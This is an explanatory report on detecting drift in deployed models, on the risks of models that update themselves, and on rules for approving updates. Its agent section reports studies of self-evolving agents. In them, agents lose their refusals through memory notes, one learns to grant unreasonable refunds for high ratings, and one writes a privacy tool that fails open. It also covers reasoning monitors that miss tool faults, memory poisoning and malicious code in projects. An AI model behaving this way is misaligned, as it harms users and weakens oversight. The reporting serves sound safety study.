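The chart gives an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, usually 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up in S. If the first four values of z are 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.2, then S goes from 0 to 1.1, 1.5 and 2.2. None of these batches is remarkable alone, but a few more like them would set off the alarm. This chart detects readings that are too high, which are the dangerous ones. A second chart can detect readings that are too low.

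The limit h sets how often the chart gives false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real shift. The table gives standard averages for k = 0.5. The last row is for a simpler chart that uses only the current batch and gives an alarm when z exceeds 3.

| Rule | Batches between false alarms | Batches to detect a shift of 0.011 mL | Batches to detect a shift of 0.034 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | about 335 | 8 | 2.2 |
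| CUSUM, h = 5 | about 930 | 10 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | about 19,000 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Single batch, z > 3 | about 740 | 44 | 2.0 |

Raising h from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays detection of the smaller shift by only six batches. The single-batch rule detects the larger shift slightly sooner, but it takes more than four times as long as the CUSUM with h = 5 to detect the smaller one. An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent batches more weight than old ones, behaves much like a CUSUM.

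These figures assume that errors in successive batches are independent. If a warm week slightly raises the errors in all of that week's batches, false alarms will be more frequent, so the manufacturer should set h using its own past batches.

Control charts can also track quantities other than errors. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study that ran a CUSUM on the MMD statistic to follow changes in two collections of COVID-19 audio recordings. The MMD compares whole samples, and the CUSUM carries forward results from earlier weeks.

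### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

If the manufacturer replaces the lamp and every image becomes two percentage points darker, a two-sample test on brightness will detect the change the same day, given enough images. But the graded tests before release showed that an ordinary vial's reading falls by 0.01 mL for each point of brightness lost, so the new lamp should lower readings by only about 0.02 mL, which the weighed samples can confirm. No patient is at risk, and the line loses very few good vials.

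Engineers can roughly estimate the harm from a covariate shift by multiplying the size of the shift by the model's input sensitivity to it. This is one reason to measure input sensitivity before release and keep the results, so that they can set alarm limits based on acceptable error. If a reading error of up to 0.05 mL is acceptable, the lamp alarm should go off at a change of five points of brightness, even if the test can detect smaller changes. The estimate fails when several things change together or when the new images fall outside the range the engineers tested.

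When the minimum fill rises from 9.7 to 9.8 mL, no input test or other statistic calculated only from images and readings can detect the change. The images have the same brightness, contrast and liquid lines as the day before, and the camera rejects the same share of vials, but some of the vials it passes are now underfilled. The manufacturer would learn of the problem through change control, or by comparing the camera's decisions with weighed volumes judged against the new limit.

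In this example, someone inside the company made the change and could tell the engineers. Hospitals often get no such notice. For example, a new treatment may gradually make a certain pattern of test results less dangerous, while patients keep arriving with the same pattern.

### Late, missing and altered labels

Comparing a model's answers with the truth is the only direct check on its performance, but waiting to learn the truth delays the detection of a shift. Suppose the line makes one batch a day and the laboratory reports weights five days later. A shift that takes ten batches to detect is then found after 15 days, by which time the line has filled another 1.5 million vials.

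Labels may also be missing for exactly the cases that matter. If the manufacturer weighs only rejected vials, it learns how many rejections were mistakes but never finds the underfilled vials that the camera passed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises the same problem for systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits compare different readers' reports, and without a human reader there is nothing to compare. The paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the system reported as normal. It considers reports of adverse events too rare to rely on.

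Random selection is sound but finds rare errors slowly. In the defect-rate example with 0.2 per cent underfilled, about one passed vial in 10,000 is underfilled, so weighing 20 passed vials per batch would find one about every 500 batches. The camera's average error in millilitres gives information much faster, because every weighed vial contributes to it, including the good ones. But it can't reveal a fault that affects only underfilled vials, such as a label that hides the lower part of the liquid line. To detect such faults, the manufacturer could run a fixed set of known underfilled vials past the camera at the start of each shift.

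Several methods try to estimate performance without any labels, and each replaces the missing labels with an assumption. One uses the share of vials that the camera rejects. If r is that share and π is the true defect rate, then r = 0.95π + 0.01(1 − π), and therefore

π = (r − 0.01) / 0.94

The formula gives a defect rate of 0.2 per cent when the camera rejects 1.19 per cent of vials, and 2 per cent when it rejects 2.88 per cent. The calculation is correct under pure label shift, where the camera still rejects 95 per cent of underfilled vials and passes 99 per cent of good ones. But if the defect rate had stayed at 0.2 per cent and a dirty lens had raised false rejections from 1 to 2.7 per cent, the camera would also reject 2.88 per cent of vials, and anyone relying on the formula would wrongly blame the pump. Weighing 50 rejected vials would distinguish the two cases, since about 66 per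 cent of them would be underfilled if the defect rate had risen and about 7 per cent if the lens were dirty.

Another method estimates the number of missed defects from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives 1,000 passed vials an average probability of 0.3 per cent of being underfilled, it should have missed about three. This can work under covariate shift, because P(y | x) has not changed, as long as the model learned P(y | x) well for the new kind of image. Under label or concept shift, the probabilities are wrong, and so is the estimate. A manufacturer can use these methods to decide when to collect labels early, but not to show that its camera still works.

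Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that later serves as the label. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents 15 of those cases. The records then show 15 correct alerts instead of 30, so the model seems less accurate because doctors acted on its alerts. A model retrained on these records could underestimate the risk for similar patients.

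Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers say this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but that the effect was probably limited because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version. Running the new model without showing anyone its scores would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

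Labels are easier to get for the vial camera. Rejecting a vial doesn't change how much liquid is in it, so someone can still get its label by weighing it before throwing it away.

### How long detection has taken

Few published figures show how quickly anyone noticed a shift in a deployed model. One comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. Alerts per day rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

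Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The paper's weekly figures allow a rough comparison with a control chart. Over the eight weeks before the week of the first case, the share of patients with alerts averaged 9.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A chart with its limit three standard deviations above the average would have given an alarm at 10.3 per cent. The share reached 10.6 per cent in the second week, so the alarm would have come a week or two before the pause. However, a single hospital's figures vary more than an average over 24 hospitals, so its own chart might have been slower.

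Nobody knows whether those alerts were wrong, because the researchers did not measure accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have warranted an alert. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

The second case, from medicines manufacturing, took longer to notice. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (November 2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a company that used a model to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The model was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site as well. When familiar words such as "sterile" were absent, the model rated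 events low or medium, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved every rating because each looked reasonable by itself. The pattern emerged only when a periodic review compared a few months of results.

This shift was between sites rather than over time, and it exposed a shortcut of the kind described earlier. Counting high-risk ratings by site could have raised the question much sooner. If 20 per cent of deviations at the original site were high-risk, the chance of seeing 14 in a row without a high rating would be about 4 per cent. The count would have given someone a reason to read the 14 reports, although it would not have proved a fault, because packaging might really have fewer serious events. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

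It is unclear how often deployed models get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation over time in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The review warns against taking this figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. It recommends that laboratories set warning and stop thresholds in advance and look for the cause of a shift before they retrain anything. That order makes sense for the vial line too, since a shift caused by a dirty lens should be fixed by cleaning the lens rather than retraining the model.

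### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

In its 2025 request, the FDA observed that developers evaluate many AI-enabled medical devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. It asked which performance measures people use after deployment, where they get their data, how they divide monitoring between human reviewers and software, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance drops. It was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. The request did not cover factory equipment such as the vial camera, but the same questions would apply.

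The FDA received more than 100 comments, and Healthcare Dive reported that commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the monitoring. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules. Hospitals wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argued that hospitals often can't see how the models they buy work, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to check them. It also suggested that reports of device problems include a field for shifts between the training data and the patients a device serves. Patients asked for open reporting and for notice when a model changes.

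Locked models are exposed to data shift too, although the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that they may carry less risk than models that update themselves and may not need monitoring after release. For example, the share of patients who set off alerts from the first Epic model more than doubled within weeks because the patients had changed.

The argument over responsibility is hard to settle because the manufacturer and the hospital have different information. The manufacturer knows the model and can compare many sites, while the hospital has the patients' outcomes and is usually the first to know about a new scanner or treatment. The fourfold range of specificity errors and the different thresholds at the four sepsis sites suggest that a manufacturer can't monitor for drift without local data.

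The request has not yet led to any new requirement. According to an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the device centre's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility of repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and monitoring for drift. It also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. MedTech Dive reported that the paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with a possible role for hospitals and others. RAPS's *GenAI*, from an association of regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments on the paper.

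Guidance for AI-enabled devices in general is further along. The FDA published draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their life in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

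## How models change themselves in use, and what goes wrong

When drift has made a model less accurate, engineers can correct the model and test the new version, or the system can correct itself while it runs. Self-correction is quicker and needs fewer people. But an update made in response to one input also changes the model's answers to other inputs, including some that nobody has retested.

### What changes, and in response to what

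| Mechanism | What changes | What drives the change |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient updates | Parameters, after each input or small batch | Correct answers that arrive during use, such as weighed volumes |
| Automatic retraining | All the parameters, at intervals | Stored inputs and outcomes |
| Test-time adaptation | Some or all of the parameters, or the averages used to normalise signals | New inputs without correct answers, and often the model's own predictions |
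| Self-modifying agents | Memory, instructions, tools or the order of steps | Ratings, error messages and other feedback on past tasks |

The vial camera is self-evolving only if its software automatically retrains the model and installs each new version. If an engineer approves each version before installation, the camera is versioned adaptive, even though the training is the same.

### How one input changes the answer to another

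In an online gradient update, the system measures the model's error on an input x with a loss ℓ(x). It then moves the parameters θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

θ' = θ − η∇ℓ(x)

The learning rate η (eta) sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ is taken here with respect to the parameters, whereas input sensitivity depends on the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the step is small, the output for any other input z becomes approximately

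f(z; θ') ≈ f(z; θ) − η∇f(z)·∇ℓ(x)

A locked model has a learning rate of zero, so the last term is zero and x has no effect on the answer to z. In a model that updates itself, x affects every later answer for which the product of the two gradients is not zero.

For a model that estimates a number, a common loss is ℓ(x) = ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the correct answer. The output for z then changes by

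−η(f(x) − y) ∇f(z)·∇f(x)

The change is large if the learning rate is high, the error on x is large, or the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the product of the gradients as a measure of how similar two inputs are for a particular model. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) derives the same relationship for continuous training.

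Suppose the vial camera learns from weighed vials, but the laboratory's balance reads 0.5 mL too high. If each update removes 1 per cent of the apparent error, the first update raises the camera's reading for the image it learns from by 0.005 mL. For another image, whose gradient product is 90 per cent as large, the reading rises by 0.0045 mL. After a hundred such updates, the reading for the second image is nearly 0.3 mL too high, and a camera set to reject vials below 9.7 mL passes vials that hold little more than 9.4 mL.

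Images of vials are very similar, so most of these products are probably large, and what the model learns from one vial carries over to almost all the others. This makes learning efficient when the labels are right. It also means that updates from full vials, which make up nearly all of production, change the readings for the rare underfilled ones.

### A reference that follows the fault

The first section described a camera that compares each vial with a slowly moving reference. A version with different numbers allows an exact calculation. The camera accepts any fill within 0.2 mL of a running average, and moves the average 5 per cent of the way towards each new fill. The pump wears, so each vial receives 0.001 mL less than the one before. Leaving random measurement error aside, the gap g between the average and the current fill follows the rule

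g(t + 1) = 0.95 g(t) + 0.001

Each update closes 5 per cent of the gap, g, and the pump's drift then widens it by 0.001 mL. The two effects balance when 0.05g = 0.001, so the gap settles at 0.02 mL. It reaches 90 per cent of that value after 45 vials. No alarm sounds, because 0.02 mL is only a tenth of the tolerance. With a fixed reference of 10.0 mL, an alarm would sound after about 200 vials.

In general, the gap settles at the change per vial divided by the update rate, so this camera would miss any steady decline slower than 0.01 mL per vial. It also soon stops responding to a sudden fault. If a blocked nozzle cuts every fill by 0.3 mL, the camera rejects eight vials and accepts the ninth, because by then the average has moved close enough to the lower fill volume. Updating the average only from accepted vials would solve the nozzle problem, since the average would stop moving and the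 rejections would continue. It would not help with the pump, because the camera accepts all of those vials.

A slower average catches more faults. At an update rate of 0.4 per cent, the alarm would sound for the worn pump after about 400 vials, though a pump wearing half as fast would still go undetected. The slower average would also need about 173 vials, instead of 14, to adjust to half of a harmless shift in the readings from a new lamp.

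### Forgetting and the loss of ability to learn

Stability is a model's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. Training a model on new data can damage its old abilities because old and new abilities depend on the same parameters. This is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a vial inspection system that retrains every night on the latest images could lose accuracy on one supplier's glass during a month when the line uses only another's.

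In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four tasks one after another, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model write examples of the old tasks, and mixed these into the new training data. This replay eliminated the forgetting. A camera model that only outputs volumes cannot generate its own examples, so the manufacturer would have to store old images for replay.

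Replay works only if the model has spare capacity. One small model in the study, trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss.

Forgetting is often milder in practice. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 30 combinations of model and further training, and counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the training but incorrectly afterwards. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with higher rates on questions about culture and general knowledge. However, professional developers designed these training runs, and a system that trains itself unattended may forget more.

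How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, causes less forgetting than supervised training on given answers. In these experiments, the further a model's outputs moved from the original model's, the more it forgot. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models learning one task after another forgot little with reinforcement learning but a lot with supervised training.

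A model that trains for long enough may also become worse at learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this by training models on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, it measured how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, began to learn less efficiently after the first cycle, one with 83 million after the seventh, and the largest, with 314 million, eventually.

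Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that such experiments exaggerate plasticity loss by switching tasks abruptly. When they blended each task gradually into the next, the loss was much smaller. But abrupt switches cannot be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found plasticity loss when they mixed all the languages from the start. The vial line has both gradual changes, such as pump wear, and abrupt ones, such as a change of glass supplier.

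### Adapting without correct answers

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new conditions using only the inputs it receives. The simplest method recalculates the averages and spreads that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. If every image becomes darker, this cancels much of the effect. A method called TENT also adjusts a few parameters to make the model's predictions more confident.

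Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested these methods on small photographs with 15 kinds of fault, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points over the 75 conditions, and from 56.5 to 81.4 per cent at the greatest strength. Recalculating the averages alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points, so most of TENT's gain did not require training any parameters.

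Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions. These were mild changes, mainly in brightness, fog and contrast, for which the original model was already at least 90 per cent accurate. A factory that controls its lighting has mostly mild changes, so it has less to gain than the average results suggest. Recalculating the averages also makes each answer depend on the other images in the batch. If every image in the batch shows an underfilled vial, the system could treat the low liquid line as normal.

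Training a model on its own answers is more dangerous, because it can make the model more confident in its mistakes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how errors accumulate until a model assigns every input to a few classes, a failure known as collapse. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports collapse in text classifiers too.

One common defence uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the new images, the student trains on those labels, and the teacher's parameters then move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the student's. After n updates, the original parameters have a weight of 0.999ⁿ in the teacher, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. The student's errors enter the teacher, which then produces worse labels for the student.

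Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared this moving teacher with one that never changes. They tested both on a standard sequence of corrupted photographs, run once and then 20 times in a row. Lim and colleagues tried a different safeguard on another benchmark. They tracked how much a model's predictions were concentrated in a few classes. When the concentration rose above its running average, they restored part of the network to its original parameters, starting with the layers nearest the output.

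| Test images | Unadapted model (%) | Adapting model (%) | With safeguard (%) | Safeguard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sequence, once | 18.0 | 27.3 | 28.8 | Fixed teacher | Sójka and colleagues |
| Standard sequence, 20 times | 18.0 | 7.9 | 31.3 | Fixed teacher | Sójka and colleagues |
| Changing faults, easy | 33.9 | 43.2 | 51.2 | Partial resets | Lim and colleagues |
| Changing faults, hard | 1.3 | 0.3 | 17.1 | Partial resets | Lim and colleagues |

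The figures are accuracies. Without a safeguard, adaptation made the model more accurate on the short sequence and on the easy images, but less accurate on the long sequence and on the hard images. With a safeguard, the adapting model was more accurate than the unadapted one in every row.

A system can therefore do well in a short trial and fail later. In another experiment by Sójka and colleagues, a teacher that moved only 0.01 per cent per update outperformed the fixed one over 20 repetitions but fell far behind it over 100. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches, but that may have been too short a run to reveal one.

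Collapse would also be hard to notice on the vial line. If 0.2 per cent of vials are underfilled, a collapsed camera that passes every vial is right 99.8 per cent of the time, and its output looks almost normal. The manufacturer would detect the collapse with the known underfilled vials it runs past the camera at the start of each shift.

### Learning from outcomes the model caused

The last section described how a sepsis alert can prevent the outcome it predicts. Retraining the model on the resulting data creates a feedback loop. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group of patients would develop sepsis if doctors received no prediction. Doctors treat more of them when the predicted risk is higher, and we assume this makes the actual rate 30 per cent minus half the prediction. If the first model predicts 30 per cent, 15 per cent develop sepsis. The retrained model then predicts 15 per cent, so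 doctors treat fewer patients and the rate rises to 22.5 per cent. With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at 20 per cent.

At that point the model's predictions match the records perfectly, but they are wrong about the risk if nobody intervenes, which is what the doctor needs to know. If the doctors' response were more than twice as strong, the predictions would swing further apart with each retraining instead of settling.

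*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, retraining settles when the model has little influence on outcomes. It adds that when predictions reinforce themselves, a model whose predictions are rescaled at each round of retraining recovers the pattern in the outcomes that does not depend on the model, however strong the feedback. The result does not cover the size of the predictions, so a model could rank patients correctly and still need a different alert threshold.

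The error can take a long time to develop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which each positive decision made a positive outcome 20 per cent more likely and each negative decision made one less likely. The model was unbiased at first, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions had settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also warns that such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

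*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe retraining needs current data from patients whose doctors do not see the model's predictions, though those patients may lose the benefit of the model. An easier precaution is to keep old data. According to research cited in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, retraining on the full history of data is less vulnerable to feedback loops than updating on recent data alone.

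The vial manufacturer would also create a feedback loop if it let the camera control the pump. If the readings drifted 0.1 mL too high, the controller would reduce every fill by 0.1 mL. The readings would return to 10.0 mL, and only the weighed samples would show that the vials held 9.9 mL.

### Agents that rewrite their memory and tools

An agent can change its behaviour through the notes it writes to itself, even when its language model's weights θ stay frozen. For each new task z, it retrieves the most relevant notes M and adds them to the input, so the output is f([z; M]; θ). No learning rate limits the size of the change, so a single note can alter the agent's behaviour abruptly.

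Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. The notes made all seven models more likely to comply. With GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful web requests rose from 37 to 51 per cent. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the notes, it was 38 per cent, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the longer input. The notes record how to complete tasks, which seems to push agents towards acting when they should refuse. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

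In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent summarise its own strategies over three rounds of software repair. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised the rate to only 66.9 per cent.

In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and inferred that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The agent that labels operators' notes on the vial line could fail in the same way. If supervisors give high ratings to quick closures, it may write itself a rule to close reports of leaking nozzles.

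When systems retrain their own parameters, the decline tends to be more gradual. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three language models through 500 steps of self-training with two methods. The models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at the start and about 70 to 75 per cent at the end, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. Periodic tests would probably catch this kind of decline early, but could miss a sudden change in memory until the next one.

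*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. Each self-modifying agent had a twin that could not change itself. On the final tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2 per cent of tasks and their twins 35.7 per cent. The self-modifying agents also committed safety failures, such as disclosing private information, in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins committed none.

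That zero comes from how the researchers chose the tests. They searched for cases that the twin handled safely and the self-modifying agent did not. A fairer comparison covers every candidate test they tried, where the self-modifying agents failed 32 per cent of the time and the twins 24 per cent. Both rates are probably higher than in everyday use, since the researchers were looking for failures, but the difference is too large to be chance.

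Failures were most common when agents changed their tools. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that should have removed sensitive details by default but did so only on request. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on failures involving tools, catching 55 per cent, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool.

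Agents in a group may not correct one another. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a closed group in which some agents at first withheld support for a dangerous proposal. Later participants neither objected to it nor reported it, and some added details.

### Poisoned inputs

Someone who feeds misleading inputs to a locked model can make it answer those inputs wrongly. If the model learns in use, the same person can also affect its answers to other people's inputs, long after the misleading inputs have stopped. Das and colleagues cite research in which attackers corrupted an agent's memory by interacting with it normally, without access to its files.

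Checking each input separately is a weak defence. In the running-average example, every vial is within tolerance of the reference, yet together the vials can move the reference by the full size of the fault. An attacker could do the same deliberately with a series of small, plausible changes. Poisoning can also be accidental, as with the miscalibrated balance, and the mathematics of the update is the same in both cases.

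Tools from outside can carry the same risk. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7 per cent of the projects. When explicitly told to check for safety, it refused 69 per cent.

### What a locked model gives up

A locked model avoids these failures, but it cannot adapt when conditions change. For example, a new lamp might lower every reading by 0.2 mL. If the fills and reading errors vary as in the earlier example of a camera that abstains, a locked camera with a limit of 9.7 mL would then reject about 8 per cent of good vials, or 8,000 a day on a line that fills 100,000.

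Medical models have the same problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes simulations of sepsis prediction during events such as COVID-19, in which retrained models outperformed static ones. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents for medical imaging in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. They expect self-improvement to matter because clinical data drift, but they call it an aspiration rather than a solved problem.

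Retraining with human approval can recover much of the lost accuracy, so self-evolution is easiest to justify when conditions change faster than people can test new versions. Engineers have time to retrain and test a model if a lamp fades over months, but may not if the lighting varies from hour to hour.

The vial camera could adapt more safely if it had a fixed reference, like the fixed teacher. Once an hour, the line could carry a sealed vial of known volume past the camera, and the camera would subtract its error on that vial from all its readings. This would remove the lamp's effect within the hour, as long as the error is the same at every fill level, and a worn pump could not influence the correction. If the camera instead adjusted its readings so that production vials averaged 10.0 mL, it would cancel the lamp's effect equally well but also hide the wear in the pump.

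## Deciding whether an update may be released

An update gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for accepting or refusing a proposed change to a model. When the vial manufacturer's engineers retrain the camera's model on recent images, they use the gate to decide whether the new version replaces the old one. A medical device maker might write such a rule into the modification protocol of a predetermined change control plan, which a regulator authorises along with the device. The rule has to work even though the test data change along with the model and some bad versions in a long series of updates will pass by luck.

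### When the model and the test data both change

Suppose the camera caught 90 per cent of the underfilled vials in last year's test, and the retrained camera catches 95 per cent in this year's. The new version may be better, or this year's vials may be easier to inspect, for example because new glass shows the liquid line more clearly. The manufacturer cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

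Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measurements that help. They work at the FDA's device centre, though the paper gives their own views and not the agency's. Let S(M|D) be the performance of model M on dataset D. M(V) and D(V) are the current model and test data, and M(V − 1) and D(V − 1) are the previous ones. The first two measurements are

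learning = S(M(V)|D(V)) − S(M(V − 1)|D(V))

potential = S(M(V − 1)|D(V − 1)) − S(M(V − 1)|D(V))

Learning is the amount by which the new model does better than the old one on the new data. Potential is the amount by which the old model does worse on the new data than on the old data, so it is positive when the new data are harder. Learning minus potential equals the ordinary change in performance, from the old model on the old data to the new model on the new data, because the old model's score on the new data cancels out.

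In the paper's toy example, performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the whole rise comes from easier data. If the old model still scores 0.6, learning is 0.2 and the model has improved. The vial manufacturer can tell which case applies by running last year's camera on this year's vials. If the old version catches 96 per cent of them, the retrained version is worse, even though the reported figure rose by five points.

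The third measurement, retention, is the new model's average performance on all the earlier test sets:

retention = Σ W(V − 1 − v) × S(M(V)|D(v)), for v from 0 to V − 1

Retention shows whether retraining has made the model forget. The weights W add up to 1 and are smaller for older datasets, falling by a factor of about 0.61 per step in the paper. At the fourth update, the newest of the four earlier datasets therefore counts for about 46 per cent and the oldest for about 10 per cent. A loss of 20 points on the oldest data alone would lower retention by only two points. If the line still uses the oldest type of glass, the manufacturer should report the result for that glass separately.

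Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a model that classifies chest X-rays. They updated it four times while the patient population changed, using 1,050 training patients and 300 test patients at each step, and repeated each experiment 25 times. In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Learning closely followed potential, and performance and retention stayed fairly stable.

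In the second experiment, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network after the initial training. Learning never reached potential, and performance gradually fell while retention held steady. The model had failed to adapt to the new patients, though it had not forgotten the old ones. An engineer who saw only the falling performance could not have told whether the model was forgetting or failing to adapt, and the two faults need different remedies.

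The third experiment used three populations in turn. Performance was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that the test had become easier. With the third population, performance dipped although learning and retention both rose. A release gate based on performance alone would therefore have favoured the second update over the third.

These measurements help explain a change in performance, but they come with no threshold for accepting an update. They are also subject to chance. On 300 underfilled vials, a learning value of one percentage point means the new version caught three more than the old one, which could easily be luck.

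### Small losses and lucky passes

A common way to allow for chance is to accept a new version unless it is worse than the old one by more than a small margin. Drug trials use the same idea, called non-inferiority. Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points and the camera catches 99 per cent of underfilled vials. Ten updates in a row could each lose 0.4 points and pass, leaving a camera that catches 95 per cent. Drug statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because companies can change software quickly and easily. A company may also have commercial reasons to release versions that are no better, such as selling the product as new.

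Repeated testing also raises the chance that a bad update will be released. A test at the usual 5 per cent level passes a bad update 5 per cent of the time. If engineers propose 20 bad updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A stricter level only delays the problem. At 0.5 per cent, the chance exceeds one half after 139 bad updates.

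### Approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. They measured performance by statistical sensitivity and specificity, and counted an update as acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

The simplest policies compare each proposed update with a single earlier version, either the current one or the original. A more careful policy compares it with every version approved so far. Keeping the original in the comparison prevents bio-creep, and each approved improvement raises the standard for later proposals. The policy makes the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure, so each comparison can use the full error allowance for that proposal.

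The careful policy also limits how often bad versions are approved by chance. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved one, and the policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a set limit. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 for a window of 15 time points. Each proposal uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the proposal's tests leave the window. A variant permits more bad approvals if the company also delivers versions that prove clearly better.

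The table gives sensitivity in per cent. In the slow decline, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second simulation, the proposals got better and worse in cycles. In the third, a developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset.

| Policy | Slow decline, final | Cycles, final | Growing data, final | Growing data, average over time |
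|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 84.5 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8 | 79.9 | 95.2 | 82.5 |

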